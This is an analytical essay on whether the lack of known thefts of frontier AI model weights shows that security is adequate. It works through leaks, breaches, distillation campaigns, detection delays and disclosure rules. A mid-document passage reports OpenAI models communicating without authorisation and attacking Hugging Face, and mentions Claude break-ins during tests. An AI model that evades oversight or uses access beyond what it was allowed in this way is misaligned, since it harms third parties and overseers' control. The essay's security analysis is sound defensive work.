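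A theft could happen without being confirmed or publicly documented. A company might suspect a theft and be unable to prove it, or prove it and tell only the police. A thief might also have copied the weights without anyone noticing. The strength of the evidence that security is adequate therefore depends on how often a theft would become public.

### Leaks, stolen documents and break-ins

The best-known losses of weights were leaks by people who had received them legitimately. In February 2023, Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and, at two bytes per parameter, took up only 130 gigabytes.

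In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral AI's private models. About three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, and Mensch said it carried a watermark.

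Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took trade secrets but is not reported to have taken model weights. From May 2022, he copied confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centre software into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google discovered these uploads about 19 months after the first one. It searched his network history only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Prosecutors announced charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

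In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the police. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The contractors who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 could send it questions but could not copy it either.

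### The unfinished models at Fireworks AI

Fireworks noticed on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, dates the company's first public notice to 9 October. 林 (2026) reports in *警惕AI資安風險* that Fireworks had by then detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets.

Intruders struck again on 24 October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, explains that they went through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 9 November, Fireworks published an update. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company had now found that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. (Secrets here are passwords,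 keys and similar credentials.)

It is unclear whether the intruders copied those models or only had access to them. "Incomplete" could mean a model partway through training or part of a finished file. Fireworks doesn't develop frontier models, so the incident doesn't change the record of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But it is close to the theft they fear, since outside criminals reached weights that the owners presumably meant to keep private. For a month, anyone relying on the first notice would have believed that the models were untouched.

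| Case | What the outsider or insider obtained | Delay before the company noticed | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights already shared with researchers | At most about a week from the first release | None after the posting |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | At most three days after the upload; date of copying unknown | Three days from upload to confirmation |
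| Google and Linwei Ding | Documents on chips and software | About 19 months from the first upload | About 22 months |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Employees' technical discussions | Not public | About 15 months after OpenAI told staff |
| Anthropic's contractors, 2026 | Ability to query unreleased models | Roughly two weeks for Mythos Preview | Anthropic's August report described it about four months later |
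| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Customers' credentials, datasets and incomplete models | Start of the first intrusion not public; the second found the same day | Three days for the first notice; about a month more for the models |

The two leaks of complete models became public quickly because the leakers wanted other people to have the models. Ding wanted to keep what he had done secret, and his employer found out only after a year and a half, with the help of a tip about his business activities. A spy who steals weights would behave much more like Ding than like the person who uploaded Miqu.

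### The case for reassurance

No prominent writer seems to argue outright that the absence of a known theft shows weight security is adequate. The argument is still worth examining because it is easy to fall back on and parts of it are sound.

Terabytes of weights are hard to move without being detected, especially if the developer limits outbound data. Several developers have held valuable private weights for years, and if thieves had made many attempts to steal them, at least one attempt would probably have been clumsy enough to be noticed.

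A thief must also use the model without anyone recognising it. Miqu's users traced it to Mistral in days, partly from the style of its answers. Somebody who offered a stolen Claude to thousands of customers would run the same risk, and each engineer who helped run it could also reveal the theft.

Many criminals have a reason to announce what they have stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, then posted the stolen material on a public website to increase the pressure. Such a group would probably do the same with a frontier model. The developer could pay quietly, but it would have to trust the criminals to delete a very valuable file.

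The behaviour of Chinese AI companies offers a different kind of evidence. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of distillation, which means copying American models by training on their answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that, according to the memo, these actors used proxy accounts to avoid detection. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes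 the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development strategy.

A company that had Claude's weights could generate as many of Claude's answers as it liked on its own machines, without thousands of false accounts that Anthropic could close. It could also record the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which is better training material than the text alone. The effort these companies put into distillation therefore suggests that they don't have the weights.

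### Why a company might distil a model that someone had stolen

The distillation campaigns do provide evidence, but only about six companies. A Chinese intelligence service could hold stolen weights and not share them, because each additional user would make the United States more likely to find out. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the US agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. But the government could know what the companies were doing without giving them weights stolen in a secret operation.

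Even a company that had stolen weights might continue to distil. Running a very large model takes many advanced chips, whereas questions sent to an American service run on the American company's chips. Weights also go out of date, so a company that had obtained a 2024 model would still want answers from 2026 models. The activity the agencies describe spans almost two years.

Distillation could also hide a theft. A student model picks up some of its teacher's habits, so if a Chinese model answers much like Claude, most observers will now assume that its developer distilled Claude. Before these campaigns, they might have asked whether the weights were stolen. A careful thief could also train a new model on a stolen model's answers and release only the new one, which would not contain any watermark hidden in the stolen weights.

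Some invented numbers show how far the evidence goes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of these companies has stolen weights. If it has them, there is a 60% chance that it would distil on a large scale anyway, and if it doesn't, the chance is 90%. Seeing it distil then lowers the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%.

The calculation has to use the behaviour of the organisation that might hold the weights. Assuming that a company with stolen weights would almost never bother to distil gives a much lower figure, but that assumption doesn't apply to the intelligence service in the earlier example, which doesn't sell an AI model.

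### Thieves who prefer silence

A spy's theft loses much of its value if it is discovered by the developer, who would close the route the spy used, look for similar weaknesses elsewhere and probably warn other companies. An intelligence service can use a stolen model in-house to write malicious software or sort intercepted messages. Neither the public nor the developer would see the answers, so the model is much less likely to be recognised than Miqu was.

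Some criminals also have reason to keep a theft secret. Greig reports that Fireworks connects its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. They can do this only until the victim cuts off the access. Google's investigators found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims, so victims sooner or later notice the hackers' use on their bills. If a thief runs stolen weights on his own computers, the developer receives no bill that would reveal the theft.

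The size of the file is also less of an obstacle than it seems. The criminals in Anthropic's report removed over a terabyte from one company, and a suspected Russian espionage group used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes. These cases show that both criminals and spies are used to handling this much data, but not that anyone could take it from Anthropic, because the victims may not have had the kind of outbound limits that a frontier developer has.

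### Companies that miss an intrusion, or keep it quiet

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days. In 57% of cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation. The median probably understates how long intruders remain, because it covers only intrusions that were eventually found. It also combines conspicuous ransomware attacks with espionage, which can go unnoticed for much longer. Google reported in September 2025 that suspected China-linked hackers using a back door called Brickstorm had stayed inside American organisations, including technology companies, for an average of 393 days. Many victims no longer had the logs that would have shown how the hackers first got in.

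At the earlier example limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could take out 3.9 terabytes in 393 days, almost twice the size of the example file. A developer that deletes its logs after a few months may never be able to find out whether this happened.

Frontier developers have taken a long time to notice some of their own incidents. Anthropic, for example, took about three months to find the first of the Claude break-ins during tests. In his follow-up letter, Representative Casar (2026) complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was supposed to read them.

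According to the same letter, an OpenAI team had seen the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated it. In July, those models attacked Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within the week, without yet knowing who was responsible. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*).

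These were failures to monitor models, not weight storage, but they suggest that a company can record the evidence of an incident without recognising it. An intruder with valid credentials can be just as hard to notice. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that somebody used Fireworks' own credentials to read driving licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber says its alerts never went off.

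Copies held by partners add another delay. According to Greig, Notion, a software company that used Fireworks to run models, first heard about the October incident on 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks told it that the intruders might have accessed customer data. A developer whose weights were stolen from a cloud provider might also have to wait for the provider to find the theft, work out what the thief took and tell its customers.

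A company that discovers a theft may decide not to disclose it. OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in from the public because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The theft of a whole model would be much more serious, and harder to keep quiet because more people would have to respond. But disclosure could also drive away customers, invite lawsuits and show other thieves which route had worked. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* notes that Anthropic limits what it publishes about its security controls so that attackers can't exploit the information. A company could use the same reasoning to justify silence about a successful attack, at least until it had fixed the weakness.

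### The arithmetic of a clean record

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose five developers have each held valuable private weights for three years, which makes 15 *developer-years*, and no theft has become known. Let p be the chance that, in any one year, a developer suffers a theft that becomes known. The chance of no known theft in all 15 developer-years is (1 − p)¹⁵.

If p were very high, such a long run of luck would be hard to believe. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5% and look for the largest p that would still produce a clean record that often:

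(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%.

This is the 95% upper bound. It doesn't mean that the chance is 18%, only that the record can't comfortably rule out anything lower. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of developer-years, which gives 20% here.)

That bound applies only to thefts that become known. If one theft in five becomes known, the yearly chance of a theft, known or not, could be five times as high, or about 90%. On that assumption, 15 developer-years without a known theft do little to rule out thefts from nearly every developer in nearly every year, though they don't show that such thefts have happened.

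Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, answers a slightly different question. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at the record, that there is a 30% chance that a thief has stolen a frontier model at least once. If 80% of thefts stay hidden, silence is certain if there was no theft and 80% likely if there was one. Silence should therefore lower the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 26%.

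The table repeats both calculations for different shares of thefts that become known.

| Share of thefts that become known | 95% upper bound on a developer's yearly chance of theft | Belief that a theft has happened, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 26% |
| 50% | 36% | 18% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

Going from 20% to 90% makes the absence of a known theft much stronger evidence that none has happened, but even in the bottom row, the record covers too few years to show that a developer's yearly risk is low. To establish with the same confidence that the risk is below 1% a year, the industry would need about 298 developer-years without a theft, even if every theft became known immediately. With five developers, that would take about 60 years.

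The calculations also depend on several assumptions:

- Every developer-year has the same risk, and one developer's luck doesn't affect another's. A spy service that attacked all five developers with the same tools would violate this, and 15 developer-years would then contain less information than they appear to.
- Thieves steal from a given developer at most once a year.
- Every theft is equally likely to become known. In fact, a theft by someone who posts the weights online is far more likely to become known than a theft by a spy.
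- Every theft that will become known has already done so.

The last assumption makes a large difference. If thefts take a year and a half to surface, somewhat less than Google took to discover Ding's uploads, the lack of known thefts in the most recent year and a half provides no evidence. Excluding that period removes half of the 15 developer-years and raises the bound on known thefts from 18% to 33%. Multiplying by five gives 165%, which exceeds 100%, so the record no longer rules out any probability of theft.

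The absence of a known theft is much better evidence against a public leak than against a secret theft. If somebody had posted the current weights of GPT or Claude, researchers would almost certainly have identified them, as they did with LLaMA and Miqu. It is reasonable to conclude that the public does not have these weights today. This matters because Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections mainly around the danger of many people using a model without safeguards. But the absence of a leak so far can't show that one is unlikely next year.

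### Past attackers and future ones

Weights can also stay safe because nobody has tried very hard to take them. Suppose only three of the 15 developer-years included a serious attempt by a capable attacker, and all three attempts failed. The same method gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next such attempt succeeds (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). If nobody made a serious attempt, the record provides no evidence of how well the defences would work.

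Attackers probably had less reason to steal model weights in 2023 than they do now. The models were less capable, and Anthropic said that Mythos made the company attractive to well-resourced attackers. The years that most support the company's security record may therefore be those when its weights were least worth stealing. A state might also have spent those years gaining access to networks and staff without yet taking anything.

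Attackers have meanwhile become faster. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. The suspected Russian group had AI agents watch for security products that recognised its malicious software. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the software until it escaped detection again. A defender who relied on recognising known software could fall behind within hours. (Anthropic sees only attackers who used Claude, and it chose its most notable cases, so these examples don't reveal how common such attacks are.)

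On 4 December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI tool called Artex to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denies this. According to the *Straits Times*, the tool can automate attacks and move quickly between organisations. If the attribution is right, a likely opponent of frontier developers can already get into some of the networks that a government most wants to protect.

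Defences have improved too, especially since Anthropic put security ahead of other work in April 2026. Anthropic could be safer now than it was in 2023, despite facing stronger attackers. The record of no known thefts doesn't show whether it is, because most of that record dates from when both the attacks and the defences were different.

### Making silence informative

The share of thefts that become public depends on how often companies notice thefts and how often they disclose the ones they notice. If companies notice 40% of thefts and disclose half of those, one theft in five becomes known, ignoring any that thieves or journalists reveal. Raising detection to 90% without changing disclosure brings the share only to 45%. If companies also disclosed 90% of the thefts they noticed, the share would reach 81%. The absence of a known theft would then lower the earlier 30% belief that one had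 occurred to about 8%, compared with 26% when only one theft in five becomes known.

A legal duty to report thefts would improve disclosure. California's SB 53 covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer could lose its best model to a spy and not have to report it under that rule. A broader duty could require developers to report any confirmed or strongly suspected copying of private weights confidentially to a government agency within days. The agency could publish a yearly count without naming the companies or describing how the weights were taken, which would help thieves very little. A count of zero would be considerably more informative than the current silence, because a company would have to break the law to hide a theft it knew about.

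A reporting duty has no effect on thefts that nobody notices, and it could discourage a company from looking. A regulator could therefore also require companies, at a minimum, to record every decryption of the weights, keep logs for longer than a patient intruder is likely to stay, and search regularly for signs of past intrusions. If 393 days is a guide to how long an intruder might stay, a company would have to keep its logs for well over a year. It could then state how far back it had searched and which copies it had covered. An auditor could test a claim such as "We searched two years of logs for every site that holds current weights and found no theft."

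A company can measure how often it would notice a theft by having testers try to steal a planted target, such as a file of random numbers, without warning the security team. Stopping every attempt tells the company something about its barriers, but when an attempt succeeds, the more useful result is whether anyone noticed and how many days it took.

If testers staged ten thefts and the developer detected all of them, this would support a detection rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74). The estimate would apply only to thieves about as skilled as the testers, and an intelligence service that has been inside the network for a year may be much harder to spot. It would also need updating as attackers improved. But it would replace the most important invented number in the calculation with a measured one, and the developer could publish it without revealing how its detection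 works.
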